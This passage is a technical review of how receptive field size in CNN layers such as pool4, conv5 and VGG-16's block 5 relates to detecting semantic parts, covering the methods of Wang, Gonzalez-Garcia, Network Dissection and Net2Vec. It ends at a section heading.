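The clusters look more coherent than the filters. In a rough count, Wang and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of pool4's visual concepts are "tight", meaning that their image patches look alike, compared with about 30 per cent of its filters. They also averaged the 500 patches closest to each cluster centre and got a sharper picture than the same average for a filter. These checks are useful, but they measure whether patches resemble each other, not whether people have a name for what the patches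 show.

### When one cluster covers several parts

Keeping only the best cluster for each part also hides that clusters and annotators divide a vehicle differently. There are around 200 visual concepts for a car but only seven merged keypoints, so most clusters don't count toward the scores above. Wang and colleagues used their denser part annotations to find out what the other clusters corresponded to.

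Most of the clusters responded to between one and four similar-looking parts. One, for example, fired on both side windows and front windows. If it fired equally readily on 50 of each, half of its detections would be wrong when scored for side windows, but all of them would be correct under the coarser label "window". The APs rose considerably when Wang and colleagues let each cluster count as a detector for a small group of parts. Many of the remaining clusters, especially for aeroplanes and trains, responded to backgrounds such as sky and railway tracks.

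Here granularity affects the score even when part size stays the same. Side windows and front windows are roughly similar in size, so merging their labels would leave the labelled regions as large as before. Wang and colleagues consider only part size in their account of the layers, but a layer could just as easily suit coarse labels because it responds the same way to similar parts.

### Why are the labelled parts 100 pixels wide?

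The 2017 continuation gives a more definite reason for using pool4. Wang and colleagues write that its visual concepts are closest in scale to the parts they annotated. Pool3's concepts are smaller and so harder to evaluate with those labels, and pool5's are larger.

But the squares that mark parts in VehicleSemanticParts are exactly as wide as pool4's receptive field. Wang and colleagues (2015) didn't explain why. They wrote that labellers drew a bounding box around each part, guided by a one-sentence description and some examples, and didn't mention a fixed size. The same group reused the labels to study vehicles partly hidden behind other objects in *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2017), but didn't explain the size there either.

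*Deep Voting* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017), another paper by the group, comes closest to an explanation. It trains a network to detect the same parts, starting from a 100 × 100 box at each location and learning to adjust it. The paper gives this size as the average scale of the semantic parts in the training set, which suggests that the original boxes varied in size. Learning to rescale the starting box would also make little sense if every labelled box were the same size. Perhaps the labellers drew boxes of different sizes, and the 2017 continuation kept only their centres and put a standard square around each. The continuation describes each part label by its centre, which fits this, but the papers don't confirm it.

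If the group chose 100 pixels because of pool4's receptive field, the argument is circular, because they built the labels to match pool4. If 100 pixels is the average size of the boxes that people drew freely, the match is a genuine observation. Even then, it is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons.

Wang and colleagues made the list of parts with the visual concepts in mind, and defined each part so that it represents one visual pattern. Entries for cars such as "front bumper and ground", or an oblique line from top left to bottom right along the windshield, seem much more like descriptions of image patches than names of car parts, and patches at pool4 are 100 pixels wide. A mechanic's list would probably include both much smaller and much larger things.

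The other reason is that the 100-pixel average depends on how the images were resized. If the short side were 448 pixels instead of 224, the same boxes would average 200 pixels, close to the receptive field of pool5. The match is therefore between pool4 and these parts at this image size, and it does not show at what scale people generally see parts.

A part can be hard to detect even when its size matches the layer's receptive field. All the car parts are marked with squares of the same size and tested on pool4, but the AP of the best cluster for each part ranges from 0.18 to 0.97. Of the 35 parts with published scores, nine score above 0.9 and the rest score 0.60 or lower.

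Wang and colleagues' objections to pool5 are also in tension. They say that its visual concepts cover regions larger than the annotated parts, but also that its effective receptive field is much smaller than its theoretical one. If only the central region drives the response, pool5 may fit the parts well. The random-walk estimate given earlier puts that region at about 111 pixels, which is closer to the parts' size of 100 pixels than the 55 pixels estimated for pool4.

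The same gap makes judging the clusters by eye less reliable. To display a visual concept, Wang and colleagues cut out patches as large as the theoretical receptive field, which is 212 pixels at pool5. The outer areas of such a patch hardly affect the response, so patches in the same cluster can differ a lot there and make the cluster look untidy. In 2015, they called this an artefact of the visualisation. When they looked only at the effective region, which they found by tracing the responses back to the pixels, the pool5 patches looked more alike.

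### Detecting parts at other object sizes

If pool4 suits these parts because of their size in pixels, its detectors should do worse when vehicles appear larger or smaller than in training. In the occlusion study, Wang and colleagues tested this on whole photographs without occluders, counting a detection as correct only if its IoU with the labelled square was at least 0.5. When they used the labelled bounding box to resize each photograph so that the vehicle's short side was 224 pixels, single visual concepts reached an mAP of 30.6 per cent across the six vehicles. When they instead had the method estimate the vehicle's size by trying ten scales, the mAP fell to 15.8 per cent.

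The errors in scale behind this drop were moderate, averaging 0.30 on a logarithmic scale. That corresponds to a factor of 1.35, so a 97-pixel wheel would typically appear as 72 or 131 pixels. Zhang and colleagues later trained a separate network to predict the size, and its error was at most 10 per cent in more than three quarters of cases. With these predictions, the score for K-means clusters from pool4 recovered to 28.0 per cent.

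Object size clearly matters, but the scoring rule accounts for some of the drop. If the detector returns a 100-pixel square and the labelled square is 135 pixels wide because of the error in scale, their IoU is 0.55 even when they share the same centre. A small error in position is then enough for the detection to be counted as false, even though the cluster fired in the right place.

The rule would distort a comparison between layers even more. If each layer returned a box as wide as its theoretical receptive field, centred on a 100-pixel label, the IoU would be 0.19 for pool3, 1 for pool4 and 0.22 for pool5. Only pool4 could then score above zero, no matter how well the other two located the part.

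## Does the answer change when detections are resized to fit the part?

To avoid penalising layers for the size of their receptive fields, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues learned how to turn each filter's response into a box that fits the part, separately for each kind of part. The deepest convolutional layer then scored highest. In VGG-16 trained only to classify images, mAP rose from 12.4 per cent at the top of block 3 to 19.6 at the top of block 4 and 22.1 at the top of block 5.

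Earlier work, such as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), linked filters to object parts mostly by looking at a few strong responses. To test the link on a whole dataset, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted boxes to the part outlines in PASCAL-Part. The final version of their study, from 2018, covers 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They left out parts that averaged 15 pixels or less, such as eyebrows, so the results don't cover the finest labels.

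### How a response becomes a box

The method starts with a crop around a labelled object and stretches it to a fixed size. Every local peak in a filter's feature map counts as a detection, and the peak's height is its confidence. Without correction, each detection is a square the size of the receptive field.

A *box regressor* replaces this square. It uses 11 numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the receptive field's centre in the crop, and the 3 × 3 block of responses around the peak. If **γ** is the list of these numbers, the new box has

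centre *x* (new) = centre *x* (old) + **a** · **γ**

width (new) = **b** · **γ**

The vertical position and height are computed the same way. Weighted least squares fits the weights **a** and **b** to training examples in which the centre of the receptive field falls inside a labelled part, with stronger responses counting for more. Neither formula includes the width of the receptive field, so only the field's centre affects the final box.

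The regressor can also correct a consistent offset. If a filter always fires at the bottom of a wheel, the regressor learns to move the box up. This partly answers an objection in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), which calls it "dubious" to assume that a position in a layer's grid corresponds to the same place in the image. An offset that varies from image to image still produces misplaced boxes.

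One filter may respond to only some of the ways a part can look, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for good combinations. It starts with 200 random selections of filters, each containing about five filters for a layer of 256. For 100 generations, it pools the detections of each selection, computes their AP, then recombines and randomly alters the selections, favouring those with high AP. At AlexNet's fifth layer, this raised the mAP from 19.0 for the best single filters to 24.2. Combining the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8, because they often respond to the same view of a part, and combining all 256 filters gave 9.2.

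These scores are inflated because the test images were also used to train the network, every crop came from a correct object box, and the search maximised the same AP that the study reports. They are more useful for comparing layers than for judging how well any layer would detect parts in new photographs.

### How much does resizing matter?

Resizing the boxes tripled the score of AlexNet's fifth layer. In the version fine-tuned for object detection, the layer's best single filters reached an mAP of 6.1 with boxes as large as the receptive field and 19.0 with resized boxes.

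Under this scoring rule, resizing detections is almost certain to raise the scores by a large amount. A cat's ear of 40 × 40 pixels in the middle of a receptive field 163 pixels wide gives an IoU of only 0.06, below the required 0.4. To pass, a square part would have to be at least 104 pixels wide in a crop about 227 pixels wide. The third column of this table gives the same calculation for each layer, and the last two columns give the published scores with resizing.

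| AlexNet layer | Receptive field | Square parts that can pass without resizing | mAP, best single filter, resized | mAP, best combination, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 to 17 pixels | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 51 | 33 to 80 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99 | 63 to 156 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 83 to 207 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 163 | 104 and over | 19.0 | 24.2 |

As this predicts, layer 5 could detect only large parts without resizing, such as a cow's torso or the body of a bottle. With resizing, it also detected cats' ears and people's hair. Layer 5 therefore already had information about these smaller parts, but the unresized boxes didn't fit them well enough to count as detections.

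Resizing can also overstate how well a layer's filters detect parts. Layer 1 of AlexNet responds to patches of 11 × 11 pixels, which are too small to show more than an edge or a colour. Yet resizing raises its best filter's AP for horse torsos from zero to 48.7. Each crop fits tightly around a horse, whose torso fills much of it, and the regressor receives the position of the response within the crop. That is probably almost enough to predict a passable box. Some of every layer's score must come from boxes predicted this way, especially for large parts.

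### Layers with similar receptive fields

The VGG-16 results follow much the same pattern as the earlier clustering results for car keypoints, with a large gain from block 3 to block 4 and a smaller gain after that. The table compares the VGG-16 and AlexNet results, using the best combination of filters throughout.

| Layer | Convolutions so far | Receptive field | mAP, trained for classification | mAP, fine-tuned for detection |
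|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 3 | 99 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 4 | 131 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 5 | 163 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| VGG-16, top of block 3 | 7 | 40 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| VGG-16, top of block 4 | 10 | 92 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| VGG-16, top of block 5 | 13 | 196 | 22.1 | 26.1 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the low score of VGG-16's block 3 to the six convolutions that follow it, compared with two after AlexNet's third layer, which mean that VGG-16 can learn parts in later layers. Receptive field size explains the score equally well. The top of VGG-16's block 4 and AlexNet's third layer have receptive fields of 92 and 99 pixels, and in the versions trained for classification they score 19.6 and 20.0, even though the first is ten convolutions deep and the second only three. Block 3 has a receptive field of only 40 pixels and scores far lower than both.

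This may be because a 40-pixel patch doesn't show enough of most parts to tell them from other things. Box size can't be the reason, since the regressor could enlarge the boxes. But the comparison is rough because the layers also differ in number of filters and grid size. Block 3 has 16 times as many positions as block 5, so a false peak can occur in many more places.

A large receptive field is also not enough to make a layer match parts well. An AlexNet trained to classify scenes has the same theoretical receptive fields as the other AlexNets, but its mAP barely changes, from 17.5 at layer 3 to 17.6 and 18.1 at layers 4 and 5. Fine-tuning VGG-16 to detect objects raised block 5's score by 4.0 points but block 3's by only 0.5. The last layer's advantage therefore depends heavily on what the network learned to do, and parts seem less useful for recognising scenes than for recognising objects.

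### Why a cat's eye and a cat's ear peak at different layers

The average over 105 parts hides some large differences. These are the scores of the best combination of filters at each layer of the AlexNet fine-tuned for detection.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Cat ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
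| Cat head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 45.6 | 59.1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Horse ear | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Horse torso | 49.6 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 72.3 |

The score for the cat's eye peaks at layers 2 and 3 and falls by more than half at layer 4, as you would expect if early layers matched small parts best. A coarser grid can't explain the drop, because layers 3 and 4 have the same stride of 16 pixels. But the score for the cat's ear, which is also small, keeps improving up to layer 5, where the receptive field is wider than most of the cat.

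Perhaps a filter can recognise an eye from a small patch, as a dark round spot in a bright ring, but must also cover the head to tell an ear from any other furry triangle. The published scores can't confirm this, but they do show that the eye is unusual. Of the 27 parts scored, 23 do best or joint best at layer 5. The other exceptions are the tails of cats and cows, which peak at layer 4, and the body of a bottle, which is nearly the whole object and peaks at layer 3. Neither small nor large parts consistently score best at an early layer.

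### Do larger parts get higher scores?

A part's size predicts its AP much better than it predicts which layer is best for detecting that part. At layer 5, the correlation between a part's AP and its average size relative to the object is 0.7.

The IoU rule probably accounts for some of this. Suppose the regressor predicts a horse's torso as a box of 150 × 100 pixels, which is the right size but 35 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The IoU is 0.44, and the detection passes. If it predicts a 20-pixel eye with an error of 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU is 0.39, and the detection fails. With a grid spacing of 16 pixels, errors of 5 pixels are hard to avoid.

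The wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people are clear exceptions to the correlation. They cover only about 20 per cent of the object but reach APs of around 60. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute these exceptions to how much each part helps the network recognise the object, which they measured by blacking out one part at a time and recording how far the score for the correct class fell. Wheels mattered a lot for bicycles, and heads for cats. Windows mattered most for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in the photographs.

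Across all the parts, this measure of usefulness has a correlation of 0.65 with AP, which seems to support the explanation. But its correlation with part size is 0.87, since blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture. The partial correlation estimates how much of the link between usefulness and AP is left among parts of equal size:

(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

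Because the published 0.7 is rounded, the true value calculated from it could be anywhere between about 0 and 0.2. A part's usefulness for recognition may well explain the results for wheels and heads, but across all parts it adds little to what size already predicts.

A second experiment supports the explanation better because it removes filters instead of pixels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set the feature maps of layer 5 to zero one at a time and found that, on average, only 9 of the 256 filters mattered much for recognising any one kind of object. Switching off these filters together lowered the class score by 48.6 points, from an average of 69.2, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. According to human judges, about 40 per cent of the influential filters responded to a semantic part, compared with 7 per cent of all filters. So the network relies on some nameable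 parts, but most of its influential filters respond to something else, often a piece of a part or several parts together.

### How many parts did the filters detect?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as detected if its AP is above 30 per cent, a threshold they call generous. Even with resizing and the best combination of filters, only 34 of the 105 parts passed it at layer 5.

Most of the failures came from false detections rather than from missing the part. For 71 of the 105 parts, a combination of filters found more than half of the labelled examples with a box that passed the IoU test. At least 37 of the failed parts therefore had boxes of roughly the right size in the right place, but too many false detections elsewhere. For example, a filter might fire on most car doors and also on many other smooth panels. Changing the size of the receptive field would help only if the extra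 context made the doors easier to tell apart from the other panels.

The human judges, who saw only ten images per filter and kind of object, were more lenient. A filter passed if at least seven of the ten showed the same thing. By this standard, 59 of the annotated parts had a filter that responded to them.

The judges also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, many of them smaller than the labelled ones. For bicycles, they named the hub, spokes, tyre and tube, which are all pieces of the wheel. For several animals, they preferred "belly" or "back" to the dataset's "torso". They were naming filters from layer 5, which has the largest receptive field of the convolutional layers. They often chose finer names for these filters than the dataset provides, which is evidence against the idea that large receptive fields suit only coarse labels.

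Some filters did not fit any single level of granularity. One responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The concept "where the object touches the ground" might cover all three, but nobody had annotated it.

### Finding a point inside a large receptive field

Keypoints avoid the problem of box size. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) asked whether an AlexNet-type classifier could tell keypoints apart and locate them, even though its receptive fields cover much of an object.

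Their first test was to identify a keypoint, such as a left eye or a nose, given its location. They trained a linear classifier on the feature vector whose receptive field was centred closest to the keypoint. The table gives the average accuracy for 20 kinds of object.

| Layer | Receptive field | Keypoints named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 20% |
| conv2 | 51 | 47% |
| conv3 | 99 | 54% |
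| conv4 | 131 | 56% |
| conv5 | 163 | 54% |

Accuracy rises steeply in the early layers but hardly changes from conv3 to conv5, although the receptive field grows by another 64 pixels. For comparison, Long and colleagues tested SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor that summarises the directions of edges within a chosen radius of a point. SIFT's accuracy did depend on the size of the region. On cats, it fell from 40 per cent at a radius of 20 pixels to 30 per cent at 80 pixels and 25 per cent at 160. At a radius of 80 pixels, SIFT covers about the same width as a conv5 receptive field, but conv5 named 53 per cent of the cat keypoints correctly.

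This is probably because conv5 doesn't treat all of its receptive field equally. Long and colleagues showed this by replacing each 16 × 16 patch of a photograph with patches from other images, chosen for having the most similar feature vectors. Eyes mostly replaced eyes and noses replaced noses, in the correct places, so the vectors must have kept some information about where things lie within the receptive field. This fits the earlier results on effective receptive fields.

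They also moved the classifier one pixel at a time through a 21 × 21 window around the eyes and noses of cats. In many cases, the strongest response was closer to the keypoint than the 16-pixel stride would suggest. This is possible because a wide receptive field broadens the peak without necessarily moving it. For example, if a response falls off from its peak as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 pixels, a shift of 5 pixels lowers it by only 2 per cent, but a classifier can still find the peak if the response is steady enough.

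Precise location was still difficult. In another experiment, Long and colleagues matched pairs of objects using conv4 features and transferred keypoints from one to the other. When they allowed an error of 10 per cent of the object's longer side, 24.9 per cent of keypoints landed correctly, about the same as the 24.7 per cent for SIFT. When they allowed only 2.5 per cent, conv4 placed 4.1 per cent correctly and SIFT 3.6 per cent. The convolutional features did much better when the task was to predict keypoints within a labelled object box. When both methods also used the keypoint positions of a similar training image as a guide, conv5 located 42.5 per cent of keypoints to within 10 per cent of the longer side, and SIFT located 28.4 per cent. The predictions for eyes and noses were still often slightly off, which Long and colleagues attributed to the stride.

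Recent work on keypoints often finds that the best layer is the last one or slightly before it. *Semantic Correspondence* (2025) follows the usual convention of cutting the convolutional network ResNet-101 before its last stage, although newer networks match keypoints much better. One of these is DINOv2, a vision transformer in which every image patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer. *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested DINOv2's layers one by one, and the share of correct matches rose from 3.8 per cent at layer 0 to 29.8 at layer 7 and 43.1 at layer 11, the last. The theoretical receptive field is the whole image at every layer, so it can't explain the rise, though the region that influences each patch in practice may still grow. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the larger DINOv3 matches points between views of an object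 best around layer 32, a little before the end.

### Does the receptive field have to match the part?

Information from outside a part can improve its detection, which suggests that a receptive field larger than the part is not a disadvantage in itself. In *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2017) built a detector that used the part's appearance, the appearance and class of the whole object, and the places where the object's parts usually lie. It scored 5 mAP points higher on PASCAL-Part than a detector that used only the part's appearance.

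The requirement that the receptive field match the part in size therefore comes mostly from how experimenters draw and score boxes. Only a lower limit remains, because a receptive field has to take in enough to distinguish the part from everything else. That may be less than the whole part (a piece of a wheel) or more (an ear with some of the head). Above that limit, extra width does little harm as long as the response still peaks in the right place, although the drop for cats' eyes after layer 3 suggests that this doesn't hold for every part.

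The extra context is a drawback if the aim is to interpret the layer as well as to locate parts. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, took features from one region of a face or a bird, such as its head, and trained linear probes to predict attributes of all the regions. In vision transformers, features from other regions predicted a region's attributes almost as well as features from the region itself. For DINOv3 on faces, the region's own features had an advantage of only 0.036 in mAP, compared with 0.266 when a mask kept information from passing between regions. Nobody has shown that VGG-16 mixes information to the same degree, but its pool5 vectors also draw on regions far larger than most parts, so a vector that reliably locates a cat's ear may also contain information about the rest of the cat.

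## Do colours, textures, parts and objects peak at different layers?

In most tests, filters for colours are most common in early layers and filters for whole objects in late ones. The peak layer for parts is less clear. In one count on VGG-16, parts peak two convolutions before objects, but by a margin of only three concepts. The answer also depends on whether the experimenter counts single filters or combines them.

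### How Network Dissection labels a filter

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, compares the strongest 0.5 per cent of each filter's responses with the labelled regions. A filter in AlexNet's fifth layer has a feature map of 13 × 13 = 169 positions, and Broden has just over 60,000 images, so the filter gives about 10 million responses. About 51,000 of them pass the threshold, which is fewer than one per image, so the filter marks nothing in many images.

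Each filter takes the label with the highest IoU among Broden's 1,197 concepts, and counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. For a part such as "leg", only images with at least one labelled part count towards the IoU. The layer's score is the number of different concepts among its detectors, so ten dog detectors add only one to the score.

Each filter gets only one label, so a filter that responds to several kinds of concept is counted under just one of them. A filter with an IoU of 0.10 for "dog" and 0.09 for "head" counts as an object detector, not as a part detector. A filter can also be too specific to count at all. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, gives the example of a filter for the legs of wooden stools. Its best available label might be "chair", but its IoU with whole chairs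 would be low.

The threshold affects how many filters match colours rather than objects. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it to let filters mark more than 0.5 per cent of positions, more filters matched colours, textures and large regions. Two filters that responded to paintings and to horses at the strict threshold both matched "brown" best at a loose one. This is partly arithmetic, because the strict threshold rules out very common colours, whereas a filter that marks 4 per cent of positions could pass the cut-off for practically any colour. The number of colour detectors found in a layer therefore depends on the threshold, which is not a property of the network.

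### Counts by layer

Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and that more object and part detectors appear in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues based their counts on human descriptions instead of automatic labels. Three people described each filter in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Other raters then checked whether the descriptions were valid. The table groups the filters with valid descriptions by the kind of thing described.

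| Layer | Filters | Valid descriptions | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Some of the peaks depend on whether we use counts or shares, because the layers have different numbers of filters. Parts and objects both have their highest counts at conv4, which has 384 filters, while conv5 has only 256. As a share of each layer's filters, parts rise from 4.4 per cent at conv4 to 6.3 per cent at conv5, and objects rise from 33 to 45 per cent. Textures also have their highest count at conv4, but their highest share, 21 per cent, is at conv2. Colours fall from 38 per cent of filters at conv1 to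 5 per cent at conv5. The trends for colours and objects are much too large for layer width to explain, but the peak for parts depends on the measure.

Widening a layer also produces more detectors. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the number of filters in conv5 to 768 and trained the network on scenes. It classified scenes about as well as the standard version, but individual conv5 filters detected many more distinct concepts. Increasing the number of filters to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more concepts.

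Automatic labels are least reliable in the early layers. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 37 per cent of the describable filters at conv1 and 71 per cent at conv5. At conv1, they accepted 44 per cent of its labels for colour filters, compared with 92 per cent of the human descriptions of the same filters. Automatic counts may therefore understate how many early filters respond to something people can name.

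### Parts and objects in VGG-16's last block

The three convolutions in VGG-16's fifth block make a cleaner comparison, because each has 512 filters and a 14 × 14 grid. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) dissected all thirteen convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It marked the top 1 per cent of responses instead of 0.5 per cent. A segmentation model, which is a network trained to label every pixel, outlined the 1,825 concepts, so people's labels were used only indirectly.

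| Layer | Receptive field | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 132 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Of the thirteen layers, conv5_3 has filters for the most objects and conv5_1 has filters for the most parts. You would expect this order if larger receptive fields suit larger things, although conv5_3 also comes two convolutions after conv5_1.

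The number of objects nearly doubles from conv5_1 to conv5_3, while the number of parts falls by only three. Competition for labels could easily explain that small drop. If a few filters matched "head" best at conv5_1, but their counterparts at conv5_3 matched "person" slightly better, the count of parts would fall even if the later filters outlined heads just as well. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that their part detectors did best at the top of block 5, but they tested only the last convolution of each block, so their results don't show whether conv5_1 would have done even better.

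A filter with an IoU just above the cut-off can still be a good detector. One conv5_3 filter had an IoU of 0.09 with aeroplanes, which were not among the network's training labels. Bau and colleagues used its strongest response in each ImageNet photograph to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane, and were right 85.6 per cent of the time, averaged over photographs with and without aeroplanes. A filter that responds to the nose and engines of every aeroplane, but not to the wings, would have a similarly low IoU and high accuracy.

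The network also relies on these filters to classify scenes. For the class "ski resort", the four most important filters in conv5_3 responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. When Bau and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent (chance is 50). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, and keeping only those 20 left it at 77.7. The other scene classes gave similar results on average. The most important filters also tended to have the highest IoU with a concept, so the late peak for objects reflects filters that the network uses for classification.

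Objects don't peak late in every kind of convolutional network. The same study dissected a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens through 15 convolutional layers. The fifth layer had filters matching the most concepts, with 41 filters for parts and 19 for objects. A generator has to set the contents of a picture before it produces the pixels, so concepts appear in a different order than in a classifier.

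### Training changes what a layer detects

Two networks with identical receptive fields can have very different mixtures of detectors. Zhou and colleagues compared the fifth layers of AlexNets trained on different tasks. Networks trained without labels, for example to put video frames in order, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received a coloured image.

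Individual filters can change too. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 filters in the fifth layer kept their concept and 117 changed. A filter for white dogs became a filter for waterfalls, and two other dog filters came to detect horses and cows. The new concept often looked like the old one, with 47 of the changed filters keeping a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. The size of the receptive field limits what a filter can respond to, but evidently still allows many different concepts.

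### Combining filters with Net2Vec

Counting labelled filters misses any concept that a layer represents only through several filters together. Net2Vec, the weighted sum that Fong and Vedaldi fit to each concept, can find such concepts. At every position, it computes

*M* = σ(Σₖ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ > *T*ₖ])

Here *A*ₖ is the response of filter *k* at that position, and *T*ₖ is its threshold, again set so that the top 0.5 per cent of the filter's responses exceed it. The bracket equals 1 if the response exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a position is assigned to the concept if *M* is above 0.5.

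Suppose a photograph of an office shows a window and a computer screen of 1,000 pixels. Filter A fires on bright rectangles and marks 600 pixels of the screen and 600 of the window, so its IoU with the screen is 600 / 1,600, or 0.38. Filter B fires on 500 of the same window pixels. Filter C fires on 300 darker screen pixels that A missed and on 50 pixels elsewhere. Adding the filters with weights of 1, −2 and 0.5 gives a sum that is positive on 900 screen pixels, the 100 window pixels that B missed and the 50 pixels elsewhere. The IoU rises to 900 / 1,150, or 0.78. Much of the gain comes from subtracting filter B, which doesn't respond to screens.

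Fong and Vedaldi learn the weights from labelled images, with an adjustment that stops the background from outweighing small concepts. They score the result on separate images, but only on those that contain the concept, so a screen detector is not penalised for responding to windows in pictures without a screen. This makes their scores more lenient than those of Network Dissection, and the two sets are not comparable.

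They also tested whether filters could be used to detect a concept in an image without locating it. For this, they averaged each filter's responses over the whole image and used a weighted sum of the averages to decide whether the concept was present. This test included scenes and textures, which have no outlines in Broden.

On both tasks, scores in AlexNet generally rose from layer to layer, for both single filters and combinations of filters. Colours were the clear exception, plausibly because an 11 × 11 pixel patch already shows its colour and later layers can only preserve or lose that information.

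The number of filters needed also varies with the kind of concept. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi refitted the weights in AlexNet's fifth layer using only the most heavily weighted filters, and recorded how many filters it took for the average score to stop improving.

| Kind of concept | Filters at the best outlining score |
|---|---|
| Materials | 8 |
| Parts | 8 |
| Objects | 16 |
| Colours | 128 |

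Fong and Vedaldi tried only a few filter counts, mostly doubling each time, so the numbers are rough. The high number for colours suggests that by the fifth layer, information about colour is spread over many filters. The low number for parts is less informative than it looks, because scores for parts and materials fell when more filters were available, even though a perfect fit could have given the extra filters a weight of zero. They attribute the fall to unstable training, because parts are small and hard to outline. When the task was only to say whether a concept was present, scores for most kinds of concept levelled off at about 50 filters, and scores for scenes at about 15.

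That easier task also helps to explain why combining filters seems to help less in deeper layers. The share of concepts on which the combination at least matched the best single filter fell with depth only for outlining. For deciding whether a concept was present, it stayed almost level, at 87.8 per cent in the first layer and 88.1 in the fifth. So deep layers benefit from combination as much as early ones do, except when the probe has to locate small things on a coarse grid. In GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, layers with a 14 × 14 grid outlined concepts better than later ones with a 7 × 7 grid.

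### Looking for screens in each layer

The concept "screen" shows how the two methods treat the same responses. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* lists filters that matched many concepts or matched several well, with their IoU for each concept. The table gives the IoU scores of listed filters for five concepts.

| Concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium | 0.246 | 0.135 | 0.263 |
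| Swimming pool | 0.206 | 0.149 | 0.309 |
| Pool table | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.257 |
| Screen | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.167 |
| Bookcase | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.143 |

For screens, the IoU dips at conv2, reaches 0.080 at conv4 and doubles again at conv5. The score at conv1 is above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, even though an 11 × 11 patch is too small to show a screen. The conv1 filter that best matched screens was also the best match for aquariums, swimming pools, pool tables and the sea, so it probably responds to blue or turquoise, and many screens in the photographs were presumably blue.

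Under Network Dissection's rule, none of these filters would count as a detector for "screen", because each scores higher for another concept. The conv1 filter scores highest for aquariums. The conv4 filter scores 0.097 for buses, more than for screens. The conv5 filter scores 0.239 for "silver screen", 0.174 for "tvmonitor", 0.167 for "screen" and 0.155 for "monitor", so it would count as a detector for "silver screen". Unless some other filter matched screens best, the count for "screen" would be zero at all of these layers, even though the IoU tripled. If the annotators had used a single label instead of the four screen labels, the conv5 filter would have been a detector for it.

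A weighted sum avoids this competition, because every concept gets its own weights and several concepts can share a filter. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped concepts with similar weights at conv5, "screen" ended up with televisions and computers, but also with ovens, refrigerators, paintings and fireplaces. These probably all look like a framed, often shiny rectangle. So the weighted sum, too, may reflect how screens look more than what people use them for.

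The table also shows that the gain from depth varies greatly among objects. A single conv5 filter has a receptive field 15 times as wide as a conv1 filter's, yet it outlines aquariums hardly any better. For bookcases, the score increases tenfold. In pictures, an aquarium is mostly an expanse of blue, whereas a bookcase has no typical colour and consists of repeated shelves and books. The "object" category includes both, so its peak is a poor guide to any particular object. The scores for rare concepts such as aquariums are also based on few images.

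### Why counts and combinations can favour different layers

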